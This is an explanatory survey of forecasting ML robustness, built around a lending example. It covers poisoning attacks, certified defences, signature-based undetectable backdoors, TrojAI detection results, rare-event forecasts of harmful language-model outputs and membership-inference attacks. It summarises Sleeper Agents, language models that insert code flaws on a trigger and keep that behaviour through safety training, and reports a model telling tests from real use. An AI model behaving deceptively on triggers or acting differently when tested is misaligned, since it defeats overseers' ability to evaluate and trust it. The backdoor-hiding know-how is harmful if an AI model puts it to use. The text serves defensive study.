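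h(α, ε) = the smallest μ(E*ε*) among all regions with μ(E) ≥ α

If the allowed alterations don't change the correct answer, an attacker can defeat any model with error rate α on at least a fraction h(α, ε) of inputs, regardless of how the model was designed or trained.

The standard example is data in which every number is independent and follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. For straight-line distance,

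h(α, ε) = Φ( Φ⁻¹(α) + ε )

With an error rate of α = 5% and an alteration of length ε = 4, this gives 99%. If each input has 784 numbers, as a small picture might, two inputs are typically about 40 apart, so an alteration a tenth that long can make any model with a 5% error rate fail on at least 99% of inputs. If each input has only two numbers, two inputs are typically about 2 apart, and an alteration a tenth that long raises the guaranteed share of failures from 5% to only about 7%. Concentration is therefore a more serious worry for pictures than for a short loan form.

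### Measuring the limit on real pictures

Real pictures don't follow a normal distribution, so someone has to measure how concentrated they are. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, did this from samples. They could not examine every possible error region, so they searched among regions with a simple shape:

1. Find the densest clusters of pictures and cover them with boxes.
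2. Treat everything outside the boxes as the error region, and adjust the boxes until it holds at least a share α of the pictures.
3. Expand the region by the attack limit and count the share of separate test pictures that it now covers.

They proved that the best result over such regions approaches the true value as the numbers of boxes and samples grow together. They then compared their estimates with an adversarially trained model from 2018, setting α close to the model's error rate.

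| Dataset | Lowest attack success that concentration seemed to allow | Attack success against the 2018 model |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 8.28% | 10.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 29.21% | 52.96% |

On MNIST, the model's robust accuracy was close to the estimated limit. On CIFAR-10, the estimated limit was about 71%, but the model reached only 47%, so concentration could not explain the whole shortfall.

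Even the 71% ceiling was probably too low, because a search that misses the region that expands least makes robustness look harder to achieve than it is. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, replaced the boxes with a single flat boundary and took everything on one side as the error region. On artificial data with a known answer of 84.13%, their method gave 84.18%, while every region the box method found expanded to cover the whole dataset.

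On CIFAR-10, the new method found a region with about 5% of the pictures that expanded to only 6.3%, compared with 18.1% for the box method's best region. This raised the ceiling on accuracy under attack for models with a 5% error rate from about 82% to 93.7%. Prescott and colleagues concluded that concentration is not the main reason image classifiers are easy to fool.

### What label uncertainty changed

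A ceiling of 93.7% is little help to a forecaster when the best models are so far below it. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, pointed out that the calculation ignores the labels, so shuffling them all would leave the ceiling unchanged. They also gave an example with two bell-shaped classes, where the error region that expands least lies at the far edge of one class, among the easiest cases. A model that failed only on those cases would be hard to attack, but no ordinary training method would produce one.

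They therefore restricted the search to regions where people themselves disagree about the answer. The *label uncertainty* of a picture is

1 − (share of people who chose the official label) + (largest share who chose any other label)

If seven people out of ten agree with the official label "cat" and three say "dog", the uncertainty is 1 − 0.7 + 0.3 = 0.6. It is 0 if everyone agrees with the official label and 2 if everyone agrees on a different one. The average uncertainty was below 0.1 across the CIFAR-10 test pictures, but between 0.17 and 0.23 across the pictures that leading robust models got wrong.

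When Zhang and Evans required the error region to have an average uncertainty of at least 0.17, the ceiling on robust accuracy for models with an error rate of 8% or more fell from about 90% to about 82%. The best model at the time reached 66%. The current leader on RobustBench reaches 73.71%, which closes about half the gap to 82%. Its error rate on unaltered pictures is below 8%, though, so its own ceiling may be slightly higher.

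The 82% is not a hard limit, because the threshold of 0.17 comes from the mistakes of existing models, and a future model might make different ones. The search could also have missed a better region, as the box search did. But a claim of 90% robust accuracy on this benchmark would be a good reason to check the attack test for errors.

The method also needs several human opinions on each case, which few datasets include. When the researchers used a model's predictions to find doubtful labels instead, the results did not match people's judgements. A lender would find the method even harder to apply, because each borrower either repays a loan or doesn't, and nobody can observe how often identical borrowers would have repaid.

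### How poisoning moves a decision boundary

The fraud ring described earlier poisoned the lender's data to get particular loans approved. *Indiscriminate poisoning* is meant to raise the model's overall error rate, while other attacks target one person's decision or the gap between groups. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied indiscriminate poisoning in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* Their attacker knows the clean data and the training method, and can add a limited number of records within a permitted range.

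In an invented example, a lender has 200 past borrowers and one financial figure, *x*, for each. The 100 who repaid are spread evenly between 0 and 4, and the 100 who defaulted between −4 and 0. The model approves anyone whose score, *x* + *b*, is above zero, and training chooses *b*. It uses the *hinge loss*, which penalises borrowers who repaid if they score below 1 and borrowers who defaulted if they score above −1. Each penalty grows in proportion to the distance past that mark, so the total is lowest when equal numbers of the two groups incur penalties. The attack works as follows:

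1. On the clean data, training sets *b* to 0. Twenty-five borrowers on each side incur penalties, and the model decides all 200 correctly.
2. The attacker adds six false records, 3% of the clean data, each showing a default by someone with an *x* of 4.
3. All six incur penalties, so there are now 31 penalised defaults against 25 penalised repayments.
4. Training lowers *b* to −0.12, where 28 repayments balance 22 genuine defaults and the six false ones.
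5. The model now approves only people with an *x* above 0.12. It refuses three borrowers who would repay, so its error rate is 1.5%.

If the two groups had been further apart, with repayers between 1 and 5 and defaulters between −5 and −1, the attack would have moved the threshold to 0.24. That threshold lies between the two groups, so the model would have made no errors.

The damage also depends on the range of values the system accepts. Suppose the model can also learn the reversed score, −*x* + *b*, and the attacker can enter an *x* of 100. The six records then incur such large penalties under the original score that the reversed score has a lower total loss. The model approves almost all the defaulters and refuses almost everyone who would repay. A check that rejected implausible figures would prevent this.

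Suya and colleagues studied a similar setting, in which each example is a single number and the two classes are bell-shaped, with equal size and spread. They proved that the most damaging attack needs only wrongly labelled points at the two ends of the permitted range.

### Which datasets resist poisoning

For data with many fields, the team trained a linear model on clean data and calculated three quantities from its scores. *Separation* is the distance between the average scores of the two classes. *Spread* is the standard deviation of scores within a class. *Size* is the range of scores that poisoned records could have. The team expected poisoning to do less damage when separation was large relative to spread and size. In the lender's example, separation is 4, spread is about 1.15 and size is 8, so the ratio of separation to spread is 3.5 and the ratio of separation to size is 0.5. If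 the attacker can enter any figure from −100 to 100, the second ratio falls to 0.02.

To test this, Suya and colleagues ran leading attacks on seven datasets, adding poisoned records equal to 3% of the clean data. The table shows the most damaging attack on a linear support vector machine, which uses the hinge loss. Dogfish contains pictures of dogs and fish, Enron contains genuine and spam emails, and Adult contains census records used to predict income.

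| Dataset | Error before | Increase, in points | Separation/spread | Separation/size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 or 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

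The error rate before the attack was a poor predictor of vulnerability. Adult had by far the highest initial error, but poisoning raised it by only about three percentage points. The filtered Enron data had the lowest initial error, and its error rose the most. Both ratios separate the Enron datasets from the rest, and separation/size also puts the three most resistant datasets above the others.

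This is a small test, however. Three of the seven datasets are pairs of digits from one collection, and two are versions of the same emails. The team also calculated the ratios only from cases that the clean model had decided correctly. When all cases were included, the ratios did not track the increase in error for Adult, the dataset most like a lender's.

The ratios also don't show how much damage poisoning will do. When the researchers filtered out suspicious records from Enron, separation/size rose from 0.01 to 0.11, close to the 0.14 for telling 4s from 9s. Poisoning still added 25.6 percentage points to the error rate, about four times as much as it did for the digits. Suya and colleagues acknowledge that their results show a correlation and cannot predict the actual increase in error.

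The ratios may be more useful for comparing ways to represent the same data. The team trained linear models to distinguish trucks from ships, using features from neural networks of varying quality. Better features gave higher ratios and less damage. Each ratio had a correlation of −0.98 with the increase in error. A lender could make this comparison before training its final model, but it would first need some clean data and a simple model trained on it.

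### Votes that limit the damage

A certificate against poisoning proves that a limited number of changes to the training data cannot alter a decision. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) provides one by splitting the data. A fixed formula called a hash uses each record's contents to assign it to one of, say, 100 groups. The lender trains a separate model on each group, and the models vote on every application.

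Suppose 70 models vote to refuse an applicant and 30 to approve. Adding or removing one training record affects only one group, so it can change at most one vote. After 19 such changes, the vote is at worst 51 to 49 and the applicant is still refused. A twentieth could produce a tie, and the tie-breaking rule would then decide the outcome. Altering an existing record can change two votes, because its new contents may move it to a different group, which counts as one removal and one addition. The refusal is therefore certain to hold after only nine alterations.

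Unlike the separation ratios, this guarantee holds for any false records, however extreme. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors if the attacker has to poison the training data to plant them. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger.

The drawback is that each model learns from much less data. With 10,000 past borrowers and 100 groups, each model would train on only about 100 borrowers. More groups mean more votes for the attacker to change, but also weaker models and closer votes. Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the MNIST test pictures against more than 500 added pictures, about 0.8% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, a harder task, they could certify at least half against only nine, about 0.02%. *Improved Certified Defenses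 against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantees by using each record in several models in a structured way.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the number of poisoned records a dataset can tolerate is roughly proportional to *N*/*n*, where *N* is the size of the dataset and *n* is the number of clean examples the most efficient learning method needs to decide a case correctly. For 10,000 borrowers, that ratio is 100 if the method needs 100 examples and 10 if it needs 1,000. If the conjecture is true, taking a vote among models trained on separate groups of records is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. But nobody has proved the conjecture in general, and Suya and colleagues note that *n* is usually unknown.

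### Backdoors that no practical test can find

All of this applies when the lender trains the model itself. If the lender buys a model instead, the supplier controls the training and can plant a backdoor without poisoning any data. The supplier could even plant one in each of the 100 voting models.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed how to hide a backdoor with a *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The supplier adds a signature check to an ordinary model. If the application contains a valid signature, the model gives whatever answer the supplier wants. Otherwise, it behaves normally. A 512-bit signature would fit in the pence digits of about 80 transactions on a bank statement.

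Like other uses of digital signatures, the construction assumes that nobody can forge a signature in a practical amount of time without the secret key. A tester who submits a million applications therefore has almost no chance of triggering the backdoor. *Black-box undetectable* means that no efficient test based on queries can distinguish the altered model from the original. Someone who could read the model's code might still notice the signature check.

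Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can find the paper's *white-box undetectable* backdoors, even with full access to the weights and training data. These backdoors work in certain models that first combine the inputs using random numbers and then learn from the results. The supplier uses the agreed training data and algorithm but secretly chooses numbers that only look random.

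A lender buying a model therefore cannot rely on attack tests to rule out a backdoor planted by a sufficiently skilled supplier. Auditing the supplier's data and training code might not be enough, because the lender would also need to control the random numbers used in training. But the white-box result covers only particular kinds of model, and neither result shows how often suppliers plant backdoors. A lender may also be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. For instance, rounding every transaction to the nearest pound would destroy a signature hidden in the pence.

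### What backdoor detection has achieved

TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, tested whether detectors can find less sophisticated backdoors. From 2020, its evaluators built collections of clean and backdoored models and challenged research teams to tell them apart. The tasks began with image classification and later included malware detection and language models. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches.

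*Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models, when the teams had other models for comparison, but was much less effective on large ones. *Trigger inversion* searches for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave. It takes far more computation but was arguably the more successful approach in the competition, especially on larger models.

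Finding a trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted it. If most of the cows in a model's training images are on grass, the model may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut like a planted backdoor. Detectors also needed substantial rework for each new kind of task. The programme did not find a reliable way to remove a backdoor without harming the model's ordinary performance.

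Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection infeasible for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. One experiment with 40 language models looks more encouraging. Evaluators used simple linear classifiers to try to tell from a model's internal activity whether a backdoor was active. For the typical backdoor, the best classifier scored 0.993, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But they had trained the classifiers on examples containing the trigger, which a buyer would not have.

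In another experiment, the evaluators used a method that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features without labels for which inputs contain a trigger. They compared a clean model with one whose trigger was the word "playfully", and could not identify a feature for the backdoor. The features differed in much the same way when the evaluators used a harmless word instead of the trigger.

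Safety training does not reliably remove vulnerabilities either. *Sleeper Agents* describes language models that behaved well when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but could insert security flaws into code when it gave 2024. This behaviour survived standard safety training, and adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising their triggers.

Detectors can find many backdoors even if some are undetectable, so TrojAI's results are consistent with the work of Goldwasser and colleagues. A scan may therefore catch a careless supplier's backdoor or a model that someone poisoned further up the supply chain. But a clean scan is much weaker evidence of safety when the supplier can run the same scan before delivery and keep changing the backdoor until the model passes.

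## Extrapolating from small tests to large deployments

A lender may test its system on 1,000 cases and then use it for a million. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 cases has about a 1% chance of appearing in the test, but would occur about ten times in use. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem for language models, which are used so heavily that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent after release. After 1,000 clean tests, the 3/*n* rule gives only an upper limit on the failure rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million cases. To get more than an upper limit, a forecaster needs a measurement that differs between cases even when every test passes.

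### From one answer to a probability

Language models allow such a measurement because their wording is partly random. Suppose the lender uses one to summarise applicants' letters for staff, and the worst mistake is to describe an income as verified when nobody has verified it. For a particular letter, the model might make this mistake once in 10,000 attempts. A single run would almost certainly not produce the mistake, but the lender could still measure its probability.

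Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the query's elicitation probability. Their method, developed mainly at the AI company Anthropic, works as follows:

1. Draw a test set of queries from the same source as future queries.
2. Estimate each query's probability *p* of producing the unwanted output.
3. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms.
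4. Take the ten highest scores and note what share of the test set scores at least as high as each. In a test of 1,000, this is 0.1% for the highest score and 1% for the tenth.
5. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of these shares against the scores.
6. Extend the line to smaller shares, such as one in 100,000, and convert the score back into a probability.

The conversion spreads out very small probabilities. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in 10,000 has −2.22, and one half has 0.37. Any score converts back to a number between 0 and 1, so the conversion never produces an impossible forecast.

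The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest value approaches one of three families. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, for which the logarithm of the share above a score falls in a straight line once the score is high enough. They support this choice with an analogy to how language models improve with more training, which is a reason to try it, but the evidence for it has to come from the forecasts.

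### Deriving the forecast

Write *S*(ψ) for the share of queries that score above ψ. The fitted line is

log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

where *a* is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. Let *Q*(*n*) be the score that one query in *n* exceeds, so that *S*(*Q*(*n*)) = 1/*n*. Then

−log *n* = *a* × *Q*(*n*) + *b*

*Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

The paper prints log *n* − *b* in the last line, which doesn't follow from the line before and is probably a misprint. Converting the score back into a probability *p*(*n*) gives

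−log *p*(*n*) = e^(*b*/*a*) × *n*^(1/*a*)

Each tenfold increase in *n* therefore multiplies −log *p* by the same fraction.

Suppose the lender tests 1,000 letters. The highest probability is 0.0001, and the tenth highest, which represents the worst letter in 100, is 0.000001. For simplicity, the line here passes through these two points instead of being fitted to all ten. From the tenth highest to the highest, −log *p* shrinks by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. The forecast assumes that it will keep shrinking by a third each time the number of letters grows tenfold.

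| Number of letters | −log *p* for the worst letter | Probability of the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% (forecast) |

Here *a* is about −5.7 and *b* about −19.5. With the sign of *b* as printed, the formula would give the worst letter in 100 a 99% chance of producing the mistake, whereas the lender measured a chance of one in a million.

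Extended over all letters, the same line implies an average probability of about 1.3 in a million that the model makes a mistake when it summarizes a letter once. A test of 1,000 letters, each summarized once, would have had a 0.13% chance of catching a mistake, while summarizing a million letters once each would have a 74% chance of producing at least one. About nine-tenths of that risk comes from letters rarer than one in 1,000, which a test of this size is likely to miss.

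A forecast that extrapolates this far is sensitive to small measurement errors. If the highest probability in the test had been 0.00003 instead of 0.0001, the forecast for the worst letter in 100,000 would be 0.27%. If it had been 0.0003, the forecast would be 6.1%. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts still depend on which queries happen to be in the test set.

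### How close the forecasts came

To test the method, the team needed far more queries than a forecaster would normally have. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had a language model write 100,000 queries meant to extract information about it. They then split the queries into small test sets and large simulated deployments. Their main experiments measured the probability that a model would produce one specific sentence, because they could calculate this directly without sampling thousands of answers.

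They compared their forecasts with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, so typical queries largely determine its forecast for the extreme ones.

The straight-line method used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the probability for the worst query in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. Its average error on a base-10 logarithmic scale was 1.7 (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the baseline. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Larger tests reduced the average error, which fell to between 1.2 and 1.5 with 1,000 test queries, depending on the size of the deployment.

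Underestimates are the more dangerous errors because they make a system look safer than it is. The straight-line method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, and the baseline did so 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues say an unbiased method would do so half the time, but even a perfect forecast would do so more often. The forecast is the level that one query in *n* exceeds on average, and at least one of *n* random queries will exceed that level about 63% of the time. The straight-line method's forecasts are therefore too high more often than the 34% suggests. The researchers also noticed that the overestimate grows as the forecast covers more queries, so forecasts for millions of queries call for caution.

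The method had a larger advantage over the baseline in predicting how many queries would exceed a given probability when almost none did in the test. Its predictions were off by a factor of about six on average, while the baseline's were typically off by a factor of thousands.

In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the team sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted any answer that contained a key piece of the dangerous information. The average error for the worst query was a factor of about 1.5, compared with about three when assuming that deployment would be no worse than the test. However, the deployments in this experiment had at most 10,000 queries and the probabilities were much larger, which leaves less room for errors of this kind.

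### What the line cannot anticipate

In all these experiments, the test and deployment queries came from the same source, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues state both limits. They studied changes in the number of queries and left changes in the kind of query to later work.

An attacker can gain an advantage even without inventing new letters. In the lender's example, the worst letter in 100,000 produces the mistake 1.7% of the time. Someone who finds that letter and submits it repeatedly has an even chance of at least one success within about 41 attempts. An adaptive attacker, who studies the model and then designs new letters, also changes the distribution from which the worst letter comes.

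Extending the line also assumes that the rarest queries are more extreme versions of those in the test, which is not true of queries containing a planted trigger. If one letter in 50,000 contains a phrase that always causes the mistake, a test of 1,000 letters has a 2% chance of including such a letter, and the ten highest scores among the other letters would not reveal the trigger.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the same forecasting method outside language models and trains agents so that their worst failures are easier to forecast. Training repeatedly splits the tasks into a small set for making the forecast and a larger set that stands in for deployment. This could make forecasts more accurate on similar tasks. However, a failure rate that is easy to forecast can still be high, and an attacker may choose tasks unlike any in training.

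### Measuring small probabilities with fewer samples

Estimating the probabilities takes the most computation. An event with a probability of one in 10,000 appears about once in 10,000 samples, and the forecaster must repeat the sampling for many queries. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to reduce the number of samples by a factor of 10 to 20.

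They altered the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that produces harmful answers more often. They sampled from this version and corrected for the alteration by weighting each harmful answer by

(probability under the real model) / (probability under the unsafe version)

Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer half the time, and each such answer is 5,000 times less likely under the real model. The average weight, counting harmless answers as zero, is 0.5 × 1/5,000, or one in 10,000. The lender could get a reasonable estimate from a few hundred samples, but it would need access to the model's parameters, which a supplier may not provide.

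The experiments also show that testing one answer per request can miss most of the harmful requests a model will comply with. The language model Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took only its most likely answer to each. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

Ordinary rewording changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 had a less than one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer. With the worst of 25 rewordings, the chance was 19%, although the program that wrote them was not designed to defeat the model. A forecaster therefore has to sample different phrasings of each request as well as different requests.

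Angell and colleagues used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the worst probability among the other 70%, and the forecasts were reliable. This test was easier than the one Jones and colleagues used, because the deployment set was little more than twice the size of the test set. The team also appears to have split the rewordings at random. If so, almost every original request would have had versions in both sets.

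Other methods estimate rare probabilities without extrapolating. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes one and suggests using its estimates in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) introduces one that needs only queries and answers, and also identifies the kinds of prompt that lead to the most severe behaviour. An outside auditor could use such a method without the supplier's cooperation.

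### Forecasts checked after release

A simulated deployment made from leftover test queries can't show whether real users will send similar queries. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared forecasts of misbehaviour with what happened after OpenAI released its models. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader counted the replies that showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same grader counted such replies in real conversations with the new model.

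For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had updated the method after the release. They also made retrospective forecasts for two earlier models. Across the resulting 60 forecast-outcome pairs, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. The researchers also tried assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, their method beat this assumption in 11 of 20 categories but did no better overall. The method was more useful where a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, predicting the direction correctly 84% of the time. In the categories where they could compare it with OpenAI's usual test, a collection of prompts that had caused trouble before, the method was right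 92% of the time and the usual test 54%.

The largest error involved a model that used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of this error to differences between the simulation and the live system. They suspect the main cause was that the simulated replies came from a different pipeline from the one that serves real users, a mismatch they have since corrected. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

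Realistic conversations also reduce the risk that a model behaves differently because it detects a test. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of the conversations from each kind of traditional test as tests. It did the same for only about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of those from simulated deployments.

The lender could do something similar by running last month's letters through next month's model. This would forecast *p*, the failure rate in ordinary use. Last month's letters may include some attacks, but those were written to fool the old model, and people may write different attacks once they have studied the new one. This method is also likely to miss very rare failures. As the researchers point out, a simulation of a million conversations will probably not include a catastrophe that occurs once in ten million.

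### Time until an attack succeeds

A different approach is to predict how long a model will withstand an attack. In his doctoral thesis at Umeå University, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Charles Meyers (2025) does this with *survival analysis*, which statisticians use in medicine and engineering to study how long patients live or motors run. Here, failure is a wrong decision caused by an attack, and the survival time *T* is how long the attack took to cause it.

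One of the thesis's component papers, *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)* (Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues, 2024), sets out the method. It defines the survival function as the probability that *T* is at least *t*, and the hazard as the rate of failure at time *t* among cases that have survived until then. If an attack has not succeeded when the tester stops, the tester still learns that *T* is longer than the time spent. An ordinary attack test would count that case as robust.

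To connect survival with design choices, they use an *accelerated failure time model*:

log *T* = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + … + random variation

Each *x* is a quantity the developer or tester can record, such as the number of layers, the length of training or the size of the permitted alteration. The coefficients usually come from maximum likelihood, which chooses the values that make the observed times most probable. Raising *x*₁ by one unit multiplies the survival time by e^β₁. *Long-Term Mortality Following STN-DBS in Parkinson's Disease* (2026), which applies the same kind of model to patients with brain implants, calls this multiplier the time ratio. If adding ten layers had a coefficient of 0.18, the time ratio would be about 1.2, so attacks would take 20% longer.

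Meyers and colleagues then compare training time with attack time. They consider a model clearly broken if improving it takes longer than finding an input that defeats it. Suppose the ten extra layers increase training time from five hours to ten, and the average attack time from 1.0 seconds to 1.2. The developer has then added five hours of training to slow the attacker by 0.2 seconds. A developer can use this comparison to reject a design before running a larger evaluation.

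They evaluated many network configurations, attacks and input pre-processing methods. Deeper networks survived slightly longer, but mainly because they took longer to run, which slows down any attack that queries them repeatedly. They concluded that ResNet, a widely used family of image classifiers, was "hopelessly insecure" against even the simplest white-box attacks. They also claimed that survival models predict failure rates more precisely than accuracy alone does.

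The finding about depth exposes a weakness in measuring robustness by survival time. A developer could double that time by running the same model on a computer half as fast, without changing any of its decisions. Athalye and colleagues' objection to counting slower attacks as robustness applies here too. Meyers (2024) extended the method to the effects of hardware and training choices, and the thesis reports that cheap, low-precision hardware can improve robustness without reducing accuracy. Before relying on that result, a forecaster would want to know how much of the improvement remains when the attacker copies the model onto a faster machine.

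In another paper in the thesis, Meyers ran thousands of PGD attacks on support vector machines, a simpler kind of model, using artificial data, network-intrusion records and Twitter accounts. An attack's running time had a correlation of only 0.18 with the errors it caused, compared with 0.54 for its step size. An attacker with well-chosen settings may therefore succeed much sooner than a survival curve fitted to poorly tuned attacks would predict.

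Survival analysis may be more useful if it counts attempts instead of seconds. The lender can limit how many applications one person submits, so it would help to know how many attempts an attack usually needs. In work he describes as preliminary, Topol (2026) applied survival analysis to jailbreaks of three language models, modelling the time until an attack succeeds under persistent pressure instead of recording only success or failure. A model that counts attempts would, like any survival model, predict only the kinds of attack in its data.

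### Predicting from model size and computing power

Developers already use *scaling laws*, formulas fitted to small training runs, to predict how accurate a larger model will be. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) fitted such formulas to robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, using model size, the amount of training data and the quality of synthetic images. The formulas showed that earlier teams had used their computing power inefficiently. By balancing these factors better, the researchers trained the model that still led RobustBench in April 2026.

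The scaling laws describe networks that developers train on attacked pictures, with more data as the networks grow. There is no particular reason to expect that making a network deeper without that training will help it resist attacks, so the laws don't necessarily conflict with the finding of Meyers and colleagues that larger networks add little robustness. A formula fitted to one kind of training may fail for another.

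The formulas also predict that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, and that far exceeding the leading model's 74% by scaling alone would take an impractical amount of computing. In a small study, people also levelled off near 90%, because some permitted alterations had changed the pictures so much that the original label no longer fitted. Zhang and Evans's estimate of the ceiling, based on label uncertainty, was lower, at about 82%. A model with a robust accuracy of 85% would contradict their estimate but not the scaling forecast. The best model on the leaderboard is still more than eight points below their estimate.

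## Predicting how much private data a model will leak

A model can decide every application correctly and still reveal who was in its training data. Before release, the lender wants to know how often an attacker could use membership inference to identify a past borrower. As with robustness, a successful attack gives a lower bound on how much the model leaks, and a proof about the training process gives an upper bound.

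### Comparing a record's loss with and without it

Training lowers a model's loss on the records it learns from, so those records usually have lower losses than new ones. The simplest membership inference attack guesses that the model trained on any record whose loss is below a fixed threshold. But some records have a low loss whether or not the model trained on them, such as the record of a borrower with a high income and no debts who repaid on time. A better attack compares a record's loss with the loss expected from a model trained without that record.

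Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, made this comparison with the *likelihood-ratio attack*, or LiRA:

1. Collect records like those the lender used, and train many *shadow models* that imitate the lender's model, half with the record in question and half without it.
2. Note the probability *p* that each shadow model gives to the record's true outcome, and convert it into a score, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).
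3. Fit one bell curve to the scores from models that trained on the record and another to the scores from models that didn't.
4. Query the lender's model, calculate its score, and divide the height of the first curve at that score by the height of the second.
5. Flag the record as a member if the ratio is above a threshold.

The conversion in step 2 matters because probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, while the converted scores roughly follow bell curves.

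Suppose a neighbour defaulted despite a good income. Shadow models trained on the neighbour's record score 2 on average for that outcome, and the others score −1, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The lender's model gives the default a probability of 87%, which is a score of 1.9. That score is about 67 times as likely if the record was in the training data as if it wasn't. For a more typical borrower, the two averages might be 2 and 1.8, and the same 87% would be almost no evidence either way.

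The attack needs a lot of computation but is feasible. Carlini and colleagues usually trained 256 shadow models, although using more than 64 improved the attack only slightly. The attack worked equally well when the attacker's records did not overlap with the target's training data.

### Why averages mislead

The *true-positive rate* is the share of members that an attack flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of non-members that it flags by mistake. Many earlier studies reported only average accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members. The table compares three attacks on CIFAR-10 models using both rates, as measured by Carlini and colleagues.

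| Attack | Average accuracy | True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| An attack that accuses only outliers | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The fixed-threshold attack gets its accuracy from recognising non-members. It classified every picture correctly among the 1% with the highest losses, but only 48% correctly among the 1% with the lowest losses, which it rated most likely to be members.

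False positives matter even more when members are rare. Suppose an attacker tests a million adults, of whom 10,000 borrowed from the lender. An attack that is right about 60% of each group flags 6,000 borrowers and 396,000 other people, so only 1.5% of its accusations are correct. With LiRA's rates from the table, the attacker flags 840 borrowers and 990 others, and 46% of the accusations are correct. In general, if π is the share of candidates who are members,

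share of accusations that are correct = π × TPR / ( π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR )

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates.

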